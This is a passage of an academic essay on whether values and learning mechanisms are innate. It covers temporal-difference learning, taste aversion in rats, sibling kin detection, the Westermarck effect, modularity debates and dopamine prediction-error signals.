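V(old) and V(new) are the estimated values of the situation the program has left and the one it has reached, and r is any reward received on the way. The learning rate α scales each correction. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the temporal difference, the gap between the program's earlier estimate and its updated one.

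For example, an animal walks along a path to a riverbank, and then to a bush with berries. The berries give a reward of 1, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and every estimate starts at zero.

| After trip | Value of path | Value of riverbank | Value of bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |

On the first trip only the bush gains value, because only the bush leads directly to a reward. On the second trip the riverbank gains some, because it now leads to something the animal values. By the third trip the path has gained some too, and with enough trips all three estimates approach 1. Derived values can form in this way, and they let the animal judge a step along the path well before it tastes a berry.

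All the value in the table comes from the reward of 1 at the end of the chain. If the berries give a reward of 0, every correction is zero and the table stays at zero, however many trips the animal makes. If they give −1, the same procedure teaches the animal to avoid the path. The method is very general, but it does not determine whether berries are worth having.

It also could not make the grandchildren rule workable. In its basic form, the method moves value back by one step per trip, so the animal must pass through the same situations repeatedly. A life that ends in a count of grandchildren is a single trip, so only the last situation would gain any value, and by then the learner would be dead. A refinement called an eligibility trace keeps a fading record of recent situations, so that one reward can credit several. This shortens the learning but still cannot inform choices the learner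 has already made.

A lifelong chain of actions and consequences becomes learnable if feedback occurs along the way, in events that recur and soon follow the actions that cause them. Sweet tastes and cramps provide such feedback on eating. On this view, a proxy gives the learner a criterion of success and provides feedback soon enough after the action for learning to work.

Confounding remains a problem, though. The method assigns credit to situations as the learner describes them. If the woman in the incest example does not distinguish relatives from other men, passing value back cannot link the loss to kinship.

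### How rats link taste to illness

When something a rat has eaten makes it ill, the feedback is delayed and confounded. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested which of several earlier events rats would associate with illness. The rats drank saccharin-flavoured water, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. One group then became ill, from radiation or an injection of lithium. Another received electric shocks to the feet. After several trials, Garcia and Koelling tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

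Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, explains that the crossed design rules out two simpler accounts of the reversal. If tastes were easier to learn about, both groups would have avoided the taste more than the other cue, and if illness were the worse punishment, the ill rats would have shown a stronger aversion to both cues. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the original paper, and that a repeat experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues gave the same pattern.

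The original experiment had no control groups, however, so another explanation was possible. Illness might make rats wary of any taste for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises, without the rats associating the cue with either. Domjan and his student Van Miller found in 1981 that such an effect exists but soon fades. They then gave every conditioned rat both a shock and an illness, a day apart, with only one of them following the cue. A single pairing still produced the original pattern when the rats were tested days later.

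Domjan and a colleague found the bias in rats one day old, using the feel of a cardboard surface in place of the light and noise. This is evidence against another explanation, that rats learn the bias while growing up because stomach trouble follows their meals more often than pain in the feet does. Experience before birth could still explain the bias, though Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more plausible.

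The bias determines what kind of thing a rat associates with illness, but bridging a long delay is a separate ability. Adult rats can link a taste to an illness that comes hours later. The one-day-old rats already had the bias, but they learned only when the injection immediately followed the taste, not when it came 30 minutes later. So the solution has at least two parts, which develop at different ages.

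In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) traced how the brains of mice may link a flavour to illness that comes later. They gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and made them ill half an hour afterwards. Mice that had never tasted the drink before avoided it two days later. Mice that had drunk it on four earlier days without harm still preferred it to water, so a flavour's novelty also affects whether mice link it to illness.

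In a related experiment, the new flavour activated 34% of the recorded cells in the central amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about threats, while plain water activated 11%. Nearly all of these cells became less active once the mice stopped drinking. The illness signal then selectively reactivated the cells that had responded to the flavour, and the cells it reactivated most strongly responded more to the flavour on a later day. Chemical signals may help keep recent flavours available to be linked with illness. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) found in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* that one pathway to the amygdala releases acetylcholine both when mice drink something new and when they feel ill, and that this release makes the learning easier.

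Illness reactivates recent flavours in the brain, and Zimmerman and colleagues count this among the brain's "built-in priors". The reactivation is good evidence for Cosmides and Tooby's view that animals need specific help with some delayed problems, but it helps only with credit assignment. The same study shows where the dislike of illness comes from. When Zimmerman and colleagues used light to stimulate the hindbrain cells that normally signal illness, without making the mice ill, the mice still learned to avoid the new drink. When they destroyed those cells, a real illness taught the mice much less. The mice were therefore judging the drink by the signal rather than by any harm it had done them.

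The bias toward linking some kinds of event and not others may extend beyond food, though it is unclear how far. Garcia and Koelling's result is symmetrical, and Domjan argues that it shows as much about fear of shock as about poison. The bias is not absolute, since other experimenters have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock under different conditions. The tolerance of long delays seems more specific to food, as Domjan reports that nobody has found learning across gaps of four to six hours in other situations.

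The evidence is limited for such a well-known finding. Domjan counts about 3,000 published reports of taste aversions but fewer than a dozen studies that use the full crossed design. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism may let mice learn which foods are safe or nutritious, with a different signal triggering the reactivation. If so, the same way of assigning credit could work for both good and bad foods, and only the signal that arrives after the meal would have to differ.

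## Why value cannot be read off sensory data

The mice that avoided grape Kool-Aid learned from a signal that their brains already treated as bad. In 2005, Tooby and colleagues argued that no general learning procedure could discover on its own that such a signal was bad, however much data it had. Unlike the arguments about delay and confounding, this argument would apply even to a learner with a perfect record of everything that had happened to it.

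In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how one follows from the other. Tooby and colleagues extend his point from morals to any process in which an animal ranks one outcome above another. They argue that the value of an outcome is neither a physical property nor a pattern among things in the world. Sensory input therefore doesn't contain it, and no procedure that works only on that input can extract it, whether by logic, association or statistics. Since animals do value things, they conclude, the valuing must come from the animals' evolved design, which they call the architecture.

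Evolutionary psychologists point out that the same infant can be something to care for, something to eat, a home for a parasite or an obstacle to walk around, depending on the organism that encounters it. Even within one species, the same man may be sexually attractive to his wife and sexually repellent to his daughter.

The example of the husband and father shows that value depends on the individual, but not that value can't be perceived. Distance also depends on the individual, since a tree can be near one animal and far from another, yet each can see how far away it is. Value can't be read off sensory data because the same facts can lead to different preferences. Two animals could have identical sensory experiences of berries and learn the same map of where they grow, then walk in opposite directions because one likes sweetness and the other hates it. Nothing in their shared experience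 would show that either had made a mistake.

### The comparison with grammar

Tooby and colleagues accepted Chomsky's conclusion about language, but they wanted an argument that didn't depend on how much evidence children receive. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind* (2026), gives an example of how little of that evidence there can be. In "Sally knew that Jane was very proud of herself", "herself" can only refer to Jane. In "Sally knew which picture of herself Jane put on the wall", it can refer to either woman, and four-year-olds know this. Leddon and Lidz examined more than 10,000 phrases of the relevant type in speech addressed to children and found none that contained a word like "herself".

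This suggests that children start with some knowledge of grammar. But a bigger sample might contain the missing sentences. Large language models have also since learned fluent English from text, though from far more words than any child hears.

Tooby and colleagues think that more experience would give a learner more facts but still no values. They therefore claim to rule out every content-independent learner, including those that nobody has invented yet. They also hoped that outsiders could judge this argument for themselves, which few can do with the technical literature on grammar.

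### From justification to causes

Hume's remark about "is" and "ought" concerns justification. Premises that only describe the world do not entail a conclusion about what anyone should do. Tooby and colleagues make a causal claim, that experience cannot produce a valuation unless evolved machinery contributes one. Their claim doesn't follow from Hume's remark, because causing a value is different from justifying it. For example, a blow to the head may change what a person likes without justifying the new taste.

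Learning routinely goes beyond what the evidence entails. Hume argued that no number of past sunrises entails another one tomorrow, yet we all expect it. An argument that assumes learners can acquire only what their data entail would therefore rule out almost all learning about the world, as well as the learning of values.

A better version of the argument concerns how beliefs and values can be corrected. An animal that expects berries by the river and finds none has evidence that it was wrong, so it can start with poor guesses about the world and improve them. It has no comparable evidence for improving its final values, because broken teeth are a reason not to eat gravel only if the animal already dislikes having broken teeth. This argument follows from what a criterion of success is, so it doesn't need Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

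Hume also held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and only finds the means to ends that the passions set. This claim about how minds work is closer to what the argument requires, but it is controversial, because some philosophers think that believing something to be good can be enough to motivate a person.

### Signals from the body

Some sensory input seems to carry value. Pain and nausea reach the brain along nerves, much as sights and sounds do, and usually signal that something is wrong. The gut also detects carbohydrates and fats, and Carruthers reports that the resulting signals help raise the value of whatever the animal ate earlier, without the animal being aware of it. A general learner with access to such signals would have plenty of data about what is good for its body.

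However, a learner that detects fat in a meal still needs something that counts the fat in the meal's favour. The value of a sensation can also change. People initially dislike bitter tastes, but Carruthers notes that they can learn to enjoy them, as they can with chili.

The objection shows that the argument depends on where the learner ends and its environment begins. If we count only the brain's learning circuits as the learner, the rest of the body belongs to the environment, and reward arrives from outside like any other input. Designers of reinforcement learning programs usually draw the line this way. The learner's input then includes value, but evolution or a designer still had to make sugar rewarding.

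### How large the core set must be

Tooby and colleagues use the term "core set" for the values, or procedures for assigning value, that must be present before any others can be learned. Experience then adds to this set, for example when a liking for one fruit spreads to similar fruits. They think only the size of the core set is open to dispute.

They propose a method for settling this. Researchers would take the choices people actually make, assume the smallest plausible set of starting values, and check whether known ways of deriving new values could produce those choices in a realistic environment. If not, they would add another starting value or another way of deriving values, whichever fit the data better. Walking, for instance, needs no value of its own, because it gets people to things they already want. The mind must register effort somehow, though, since a person who walks ten feet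 for a reward may refuse to walk ten miles for it.

Tooby and colleagues admit that psychologists have made little progress with such an inventory, but they expect it to be long, with separate entries for friendship, disease, snakes, spiders, rivals, being watched and scores of other things.

Their argument from Hume does not support so long a list. At most, it shows that the core set is not empty, and a single general drive, such as a drive to predict one's own sensations, would be enough to meet that requirement. The architecture would supply this drive, but the drive would contain nothing about snakes or friends, so what the architecture supplies need not be specific in content.

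Tooby and colleagues again appeal to mismatched criteria to argue for many values rather than one, pointing out that flavour is no basis for choosing friends. But different criteria can serve the same final value. A builder judges cement by its strength and a contract by its wording, and may want both in order to build one house. By their own test for separate domains, Tooby and colleagues have to show that no shared starting set could generate the different criteria through ordinary experience. They assert this for mates, food, dangers, children and status, but do not carry out the derivations that would test it.

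Tooby and colleagues have a more persuasive argument about what a value attaches to. An animal cannot prefer to avoid snakes unless its brain can pick them out, so an evolved fear of snakes requires at least a crude evolved concept of a snake. The concept may be very crude. They suggest that one cue that reliably separates males from females could, in principle, be enough to get sexual preferences started, after which experience would fill in the rest. The argument works well for values that concern kinds of things in the outside world, but less well for sweetness, because a receptor on the tongue can pick out sugar without any concept of food.

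### Brothers and sisters

The most detailed evidence for a specific entry in the core set concerns siblings. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed that the brain keeps an estimate of how closely related each familiar person is, called the kinship index, which governs both generosity and sexual aversion. They argue that a child could not learn which cues indicate kinship, because checking a cue would require already knowing who its relatives were, and that evolution must therefore have specified the cues.

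They predicted two cues that children use to identify their siblings. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which in ancestral conditions was a very good sign that the baby was its sibling. A younger child was not yet born when its mother nursed the older one, so it must rely on another cue, such as how many years the two live together while growing up.

Lieberman and colleagues tested this on more than 600 people, most of them young adults. Some reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. Others ranked 19 acts, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister, by how wrong they were, or judged how disgusting they would find sexual contact with their own sibling. The table gives the correlation between each response and the number of years the respondent had lived with the sibling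 before turning 18.

| Response | Maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism toward the sibling (287 pairs) | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest (74 people) | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling, ranked against other acts (243 people) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling, men's ratings (246 pairs) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

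Among people who lacked the maternal cue, those who had lived with a sibling for longer were more generous to that sibling and more averse to incest. The correlations are moderate, accounting for 6% to 17% of the variation in responses. Among people who had the cue, the number of years together made no clear difference.

A simpler explanation might be that familiarity increases affection and reduces sexual interest, whoever the other person is. That would account for the positive correlations without a kinship index. But it would not explain why years together stop predicting the responses when the maternal cue is present, which is the study's best evidence for a mechanism that detects kin. Lieberman and colleagues also found that years together predicted the responses better than people's beliefs about whether a sibling was a biological relative. Even among people who believed a sibling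 was adopted or a stepsibling, more years together went with more altruism and more aversion.

The evidence for the maternal cue is uneven. Nobody observed what the respondents had seen as children, so a respondent counted as having had the cue if he or she had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother. The difference was clear for altruism, which averaged 8.5 points with the cue and 7.0 without it on a scale from 0 to 16, but small for disgust. Men gave the highest possible disgust rating for 78% of sisters with the cue and 69% without it, and the averages on the 50-point ranking were 46.9 and 46.3.

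Only older siblings could have had the cue, so the fairest comparison is between older siblings who had it and those who did not. In that comparison, the cue predicted altruism even after Lieberman and colleagues controlled for how long the siblings had lived together, but only 26 of the 128 pairs lacked it. The corresponding result for moral opposition comes from 30 people. The sample sizes imply that three of them lacked the cue, which is far too few to show how its absence affects moral judgement.

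The study was also correlational, and Lieberman and colleagues accept that some unidentified cue, closely tied to the two they measured, might explain the results. Still, their results suggest that the idea of an innate value needs correcting, since nobody is born with an aversion to a particular brother. If the model is right, evolution supplied a rule for identifying siblings and an attitude toward them, and people learn who their siblings are through up to 18 years of experience.

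### Unrelated children who grew up together

In 1891 the Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together as children feel little sexual attraction to each other as adults. Researchers now call this the Westermarck effect. Unrelated children who grow up together are a good test of it, because neither kinship nor a ban on sex between siblings can explain any aversion they feel.

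Children in Israeli communal settlements, called kibbutzim, grew up in groups of about the same age. In a 1971 study, Joseph Shepher looked at all 65 second-generation adolescents and adults in one kibbutz and found no heterosexual activity or marriage within a peer group. Across all the kibbutzim, none of the 2,769 marriages of second-generation adults were within a peer group either, according to the study's abstract in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*.

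How much a count of zero shows depends on how many marriages within peer groups one would expect if there were no aversion. If the groups were small and people often married someone a few years older or younger, the expected number might be low. Marriage records are also weak evidence of desire. For *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (2009), Shor and Simchai interviewed people who had grown up in kibbutzim and found that they had often been attracted to their peers, while aversion was rare. Other researchers criticized the study, and Shor and Simchai replied in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012). By contrast, Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel found that kibbutz peers who had lived together for longer reported more altruism and stronger sexual aversion toward each other.

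People can be attracted to each other without marrying. But if the interviews are accurate, something other than aversion must explain the lack of marriages, perhaps a fear of causing trouble in a close-knit group.

In *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos*, Wolf compares the kibbutzim with "minor marriages" in China and Taiwan, in which a family took in a baby girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. According to a Pearson textbook's summary of Wolf's evidence, these couples had fewer children and were more likely to have affairs and to divorce than couples who had not grown up together. A smaller study in Lebanon, whose abstract PsychTable also reproduces, found that marriages between the children of two brothers produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than marriages between other first cousins.

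The Taiwanese case is more impressive, because the families wanted these marriages to succeed, and it is hard to see who would have taught the couples to dislike being married to each other. But fertility and divorce are indirect measures of desire. Girls whose parents had given them away might have been less healthy or treated worse, and either could have led to fewer children and unhappier marriages.

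It is also unclear which cue was responsible. *Beyond Westermarck* argues that the kibbutz and Taiwanese data fit two alternative explanations, that people avoid those who had the same woman as a mother figure or that they avoid those who resemble their own mother. These cases therefore support some effect of a shared childhood but don't show exactly how it works.

### Values that follow from beliefs

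Most of what adults value varies more between societies than an aversion to incest does. People like the food, music and clothes of their own society, and no core set of values could include all of these in advance. Carruthers proposes that humans have an evolved mechanism for acquiring such values, and that it works the same way in every domain.

He thinks it works on top of innate systems for food, water, warmth, fear, anger, mating and the care of young, among others. Each responds to its own inputs, but all produce positive or negative feelings on a common scale. Bees, for example, can trade off a stronger sugar solution against more painful heat. He argues that humans differ from other animals in that a belief about how good something is strongly affects how good it feels.

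Much of the evidence comes from experiments on expectation. People enjoy a wine more when its price leads them to expect a better one, and clean air smells unpleasant to people who expect body odour. In one experiment, children were told that an invented group called Squarefaces was good and another, Thinfaces, was bad. Their attitudes on an indirect test then matched what they had been told. Repeatedly pairing groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not have this effect.

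People who have to choose between two things they rate equally tend to prefer the one they chose afterwards. Carruthers reports that this happens even in people with severe amnesia, who soon forget having chosen, and in children under three who chose without seeing the options. It also happens when experimenters trick people into thinking they made a choice. He suggests that people interpret their own choice as a sign that one thing is better, and that this belief then changes their feelings, but he says nobody has tested this explanation.

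Separate mechanisms for each domain, such as one for learning which foods are safe, might explain some of these effects. But in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, Carruthers argues that the effects of choice and the effects of placebos on pain are hard to explain as separate adaptations. He prefers a single mechanism that evolved because members of small hunter-gatherer societies had to adopt their group's values quickly or face ridicule and exclusion. This evolutionary explanation is plausible but conjectural. He doubts that the mechanism is a by-product of general intelligence, because he knows of no evidence that more intelligent people respond more strongly to placebos. This is weak support, since a lack of evidence for a correlation does not show that there is none.

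If Carruthers is right, the mind's architecture contains a procedure for assigning value that is not limited to particular kinds of content. The same process can make a child like a food, a dance or a group of people after hearing that it is good. Carruthers is unsure whether to call this view nativist or empiricist. But the procedure does not create value from bare facts, because the child must already have some grasp of "good" that is connected to its feelings. Without that, hearing that something is good would only teach the child another fact about how people talk.

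The procedure also could not easily replace a specific aversion to people one grew up with. The Taiwanese couples probably grew up hearing that they would marry, from families who thought the match was a good one. If their later troubles came from a lack of desire, believing that the marriage was good was not enough to make them want it.

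## Whether many criteria of success require many learning mechanisms

If the core set includes a taste for sweet food, a fear of snakes and an aversion to sex with siblings, people start life with several criteria of success. Cosmides and Tooby went further in 1994, arguing that because what counts as a mistake differs between domains, there must be as many specialized mechanisms as there are domains with "incommensurate" definitions of success, meaning ones that share no common measure. Ermer and colleagues repeated the inference in 2007, arguing that an all-purpose mental program is no more feasible than Stoppit, a spray in a Gary Larson cartoon that stops dripping taps, taxis, crying babies and charging elephants.

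But a spray does the same thing to whatever it hits, while a learner changes what it does in response to results. It can learn to treat babies and elephants very differently, as long as something in it detects that the crying has stopped or that the elephant has gone. The inference therefore depends on what "mechanism" means. If a nerve ending that responds to heat counts as a mechanism, then a mind with many criteria has many mechanisms almost by definition. But it does not follow that the mind has many separate procedures for learning, which is a much stronger claim.

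### One learner with four kinds of reward

A simple design shows the gap. Imagine an artificial child that lives around a campfire. It has four built-in inputs, for food eaten (F), pain (P), warmth (W) and approval from a companion (A), and a fixed formula combines them into one reward:

r = 4F − 6P + 2W + 3A

The weights are arbitrary. For each action in each situation, the child stores a value Q, which starts at zero. After every attempt, the same rule moves that value part of the way toward the reward:

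Q ← Q + α × (r − Q)

This is the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, for actions with immediate results. In this example, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the child tries each action three times.

| Situation | Action | Inputs | Reward | Value after three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat in the fire | Grab it | F = 1, P = 1 | −2 | −1.75 |
| Meat in the fire | Let it cool first | F = 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
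| Cold night | Sleep away from the fire | none | 0 | 0 |
| Cold night | Sleep beside the fire | W = 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Hungry companion | Keep all the food | F = 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Hungry companion | Share half | F = 0.5, A = 1 | 5 | 4.375 |

If the child now picks the action with the highest value, it lets the meat cool, sleeps beside the fire and shares its food. Eating, avoiding injury, keeping warm and getting on with companions have different standards of success, but the child has one learning rule and one policy, a learned set of choices for all situations. If we change only the reward formula, lowering the weight on approval from 3 to 1, sharing earns only 3 and the child learns to keep its food.

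The four criteria differ, but the formula puts them on a common scale. As in the formula for the treatment of relatives, the domain-specific content is in the reward and its detectors. A more realistic version would also reduce the weight on food as the child fills up. Each new criterion adds to the part that evaluates outcomes, but there is still only one learning rule. This shows that the inference from many criteria to many learning mechanisms is invalid. Whether brains work this way, and whether evolution would have favoured such a design over its rivals, are separate questions.

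### Built-in knowledge and built-in motives

Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, found a similar gap but described it in terms of knowledge instead of reward. The massive modularity hypothesis is that the mind, including the parts that reason and form beliefs, consists mostly or entirely of innate mechanisms, each dedicated to its own domain. Samuels contrasts it with what he calls the Library Model of Cognition. On this model, people are born with specialized bodies of information, for instance about physical objects or other minds, and general-purpose mechanisms draw on all of them.

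Samuels thinks that Cosmides and Tooby conflate two meanings of "domain-general mechanism". The term can mean a mechanism that is not dedicated to one domain, or one that also has no innate information about any domain. He accepts for the sake of argument that a mind without such information could not have evolved. But a mechanism that serves many domains could have innate information about what counts as an error in each, so it would not have to learn those standards.

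This reply needs amending to cover values. Samuels describes innate knowledge as a set of representations that are true or false, and that are "inert" until some mechanism uses them. A standard of success also has to shape what a person wants, and a man might correctly believe that sex with his sister would reduce his fitness and still want it. Samuels's objection holds if the library also includes something that makes outcomes attractive or unpleasant, like the reward inputs of the campfire child.

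The two models are hard to tell apart experimentally. In the standard false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. Samuels cites findings that autistic adolescents and adults often had difficulty with this task even when their IQs were in the normal range, while people with Williams syndrome, who typically had IQs in the 50s and 60s, routinely passed it. Either an impaired mechanism specialized for reasoning about minds or an impaired body of knowledge about minds would explain the autistic group's difficulty. Samuels argues that both models can also explain why people with Williams syndrome failed some harder tasks of the same kind.

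In *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, a revision of an essay from 2000, the philosopher David Buller says he thinks the example of the woman who chooses a mate by her taste in food confuses good choices with the mechanisms that produce them. Suppose a girl learns by watching people and copying them. She sees her parents pick plump, juicy peaches and does the same. When she later looks for a mate, she doesn't look for a plump, juicy man, because she now watches how other women choose men. Buller offers the case only as an illustration, and it works as one, but it does not explain why she wants a mate or whom she should copy.

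Buller, who expanded his critique into a book in 2005, also doubts that evolution determined the specialized structures in adult brains. The young brain grows more connections than it keeps, and activity, mainly from the senses, largely determines which survive. For example, infants prefer to look at three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and they like real faces no better. Yet a fairly large part of the adult brain is devoted to recognizing faces. If Buller is right, adults could have as many specialized mechanisms as Cosmides and Tooby expect, but a general process would have built them.

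He compares this process to the immune system, which makes antibodies to suit the infections it meets instead of inheriting one for every disease. The comparison partly supports Cosmides and Tooby, since the procedure can be this general only because the body already has a standard for which antibodies to keep. Immune cells multiply when their antibodies bind to something foreign, and the body removes many of the cells that attack its own tissue.

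Buller goes too far when he concludes that, because genes do not direct the pruning, natural selection has not shaped the specialized structures. Selection can favour a simple bias because of the structure it reliably leads to. An interest in three blobs would be of little use to an infant if it did not usually lead to an interest in faces.

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, come closest to the campfire design. They agree with Cosmides and Tooby that a blank slate could not have evolved, and propose a set of evolved motives. Hunger gives a child a problem to solve, and relief from hunger marks success, but the child may relieve its hunger by crying for its mother, copying someone else, stumbling on food or making a plan. Their fairly long list of motives also includes status, sex, safety, love and a sense of accomplishment.

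They argue that general mechanisms are useful because many problems never recur in the same form. Observers have seen house sparrows trigger automatic sensors to open the doors of a bus station, and crows use passing cars to crack palm nuts. Ancestral ravens certainly experienced hunger, but presumably never encountered meat on a string. When the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, some ravens worked out how to pull up a length with the beak, hold it down with a foot and pull again.

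Chiappe and MacDonald count the learning of taste aversions and of language as specialized, so one learning rule is probably not enough for a whole animal. But rats seem to need a specialized way of learning about poisons because illness comes hours after the meal and many other things happen in between. A separate criterion for illness would not by itself require a separate learning mechanism. On this evidence, the number of learning mechanisms depends more on how many different ways causes and effects are connected than on how many things an animal values.

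### What Cosmides and Tooby concede and what they defend

Shapiro and Epstein, two other critics, pointed out that the same screwdriver can drive a screw in or take it out. Tooby and Cosmides (1998) replied in *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences* that this leaves out whatever decides which way to turn the screwdriver. That machinery has to distinguish the two tasks, so it has domain-specific elements. This is a fair answer, and it also applies to the campfire child, whose reward formula and learned values both distinguish food from company. But domain-specific elements like these are not separate learning mechanisms.

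In the same reply, Tooby and Cosmides rejected the idea that everything in the mind must be either domain-specific or domain-general. They compared the mind to the body, where very different organs copy genes into RNA in the same way, but only some tissues use haemoglobin to carry oxygen. They had already proposed a fairly general mechanism for judging how often things happen. In 1994 they had also allowed that general mechanisms could produce fit behaviour if they were "embedded in a constellation of specialized mechanisms".

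Wheeler and Atkinson suspect a contradiction here, since Cosmides and Tooby also argue that general mechanisms are implausible in principle. The two positions are compatible if the in-principle argument applies only to minds made up entirely of general mechanisms. But then it cannot show that each criterion needs its own specialized learning mechanism, because it does not rule out a mind with a few general learners and many specialized evaluators.

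Cosmides and Tooby need their argument from efficiency to support a larger number of mechanisms. Ermer and colleagues reject the assumption that scientists should posit as few specialized mechanisms as possible. Natural selection tends to replace designs with better ones, and they think a mechanism with one job will usually do it better than a mechanism with several. They give the example of pregnancy sickness. Some plant toxins that an adult liver handles easily can harm an embryo, and a woman could hardly learn this from her own experience. They propose that women's food aversions evolved to be easier to trigger early in pregnancy, when the embryo is most vulnerable, and to relax later, when women need more calories.

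Ermer and colleagues argue that no elegant solution would be possible if the same mechanism had to produce both pregnancy sickness and mate choice. But by their own account, the solution is an adjustment to an existing aversion. In the campfire design, this would be a temporary increase in the penalty for certain smells and tastes. The learning rule would stay the same and could still serve mate choice, so the example supports a specialized evaluator but doesn't support a specialized learner.

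Samuels raises a related objection to the efficiency argument: a mechanism that treats all problems alike may well do worse than a specialized one, but he sees no argument that it would do worse if it had specialized knowledge for each problem. Wheeler and Atkinson looked for an answer in robotics. Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms, combined a general planning program with built-in knowledge of its small world. It worked, but very slowly, even though almost nothing around it moved. Rodney Brooks and his colleagues built robots from simple special-purpose layers, such as one for avoiding obstacles. These robots were faster and coped with ordinary offices, where one collected empty drink cans.

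Wheeler and Atkinson conclude that general mechanisms might have solved our ancestors' problems, but that specialized mechanisms, where available, would have outcompeted them. Shakey's slowness is weak evidence about learning, because the robot was slow at planning, and planning several moves ahead takes time even when the goal is fully specified. Salatiello's 2026 review, *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that modular organization is critical to people's efficient learning and strong generalization. Even if so, the modules could be for seeing, remembering and moving, each of which serves many criteria of success.

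### How finely to divide a domain

Counting mechanisms by counting domains also requires a way to tell where one domain ends and the next begins. Sperber (2001), who coined the phrase "massive modularity" for his own view, asked in *In Defense of Massive Modularity* whether the relevant domains are as large as naive physics or as small as the fear of snakes. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths called this kind of difficulty the grain problem.

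Atkinson and Wheeler (2003), in *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning*, explain the grain problem with Sterelny and Griffiths's example of mate choice. Choosing a mate may be one problem or several, such as finding someone of the opposite sex, someone likely to have children and someone likely to be a good parent. Finding someone likely to have children then divides into judging age, health and perhaps status. Each description is accurate, and evolutionary theory does not seem to favour any one. The rule of one mechanism per domain therefore predicts one mechanism for choosing mates, or three, or more, depending on the description.

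A psychologist could find out how many mechanisms guide mate choice and then divide the domain into that many problems. Sterelny and Griffiths object that this reverses the explanation. If mate choice counted as one problem because one mechanism guided it, the problem could hardly explain why there is only one mechanism.

Wheeler and Atkinson found that the same difficulty affects the words "general" and "specialized". Some predators attack crabs with pincers and others crush them. No fact about the crab determines whether these attacks belong to separate domains, which would make its hard shell a general solution to several problems, or to a single domain, which would make the shell a specialized solution to one.

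The test that Tooby and colleagues proposed in 2005 separates domains by their starting values, so in principle it could count those values. That count need not match the number of learning mechanisms, since the campfire child has four starting values but only one way of learning from them. An engineer could also look at the child's wiring to find out how many inputs feed the reward.

### Dopamine as a shared teaching signal

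The campfire child learns from the gap between the reward it received and the value it had stored. Neuroscientists have looked for a similar signal in brains, and certain midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine seem to send one to large parts of the brain.

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded these cells in monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice made the cells fire. Once a light or a sound regularly came before the juice, the cells fired at that cue and no longer at the juice. If the cue came but the juice did not, their firing fell around the time the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the error in temporal-difference learning behaves the same way. It is positive when things go better than predicted, zero when they go as predicted and negative when they go worse. Neuroscientists call it a reward prediction error.

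The signal can also combine different kinds of reward. Armin Lak, William Stauffer and Schultz found in 2014 that the cells' responses reflected how much a monkey preferred one reward to another, whether the rewards differed in type, amount or risk. This is good evidence for a common scale, at least for food and drink.

Later experiments have shown that dopamine conveys more than a single value. Will Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that when mice received a medium-sized reward, some dopamine cells responded as though it were better than expected and others as though it were worse. Together, such cells could represent the whole range of likely rewards as well as the average, though still on a single scale.

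Other results are harder to reconcile with a single teaching signal. Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded more than 300 dopamine cells while mice ran through a virtual maze, and reported in 2019 that different groups of cells also responded to variables such as the mouse's position and speed. William Menegas and colleagues found in 2018 that dopamine cells connected to the tail of the striatum, a region involved in learning which actions to take, respond to threats such as puffs of air and help mice learn to avoid them. Greenstreet and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine in the same region can signal how unexpected an action was, regardless of reward. They think this signal helps turn repeated actions into habits.

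The brain therefore probably has several teaching signals, perhaps separate ones for reward, threat and habit. That is more than the campfire child has, but these divisions do not match domains such as food, mates and relatives. But the experiments mostly used drinks, sounds and puffs of air, so they could easily have missed divisions by domain.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a model of the whole brain that combines general learning with specialized rewards. In *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*, which he revised in 2026, he suggests that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, including the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and most of the striatum. In his model, the learning procedures and overall wiring of these regions are innate, but their outputs are useless to a newborn and become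 useful through experience. The rest of the brain, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, does not learn from scratch and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

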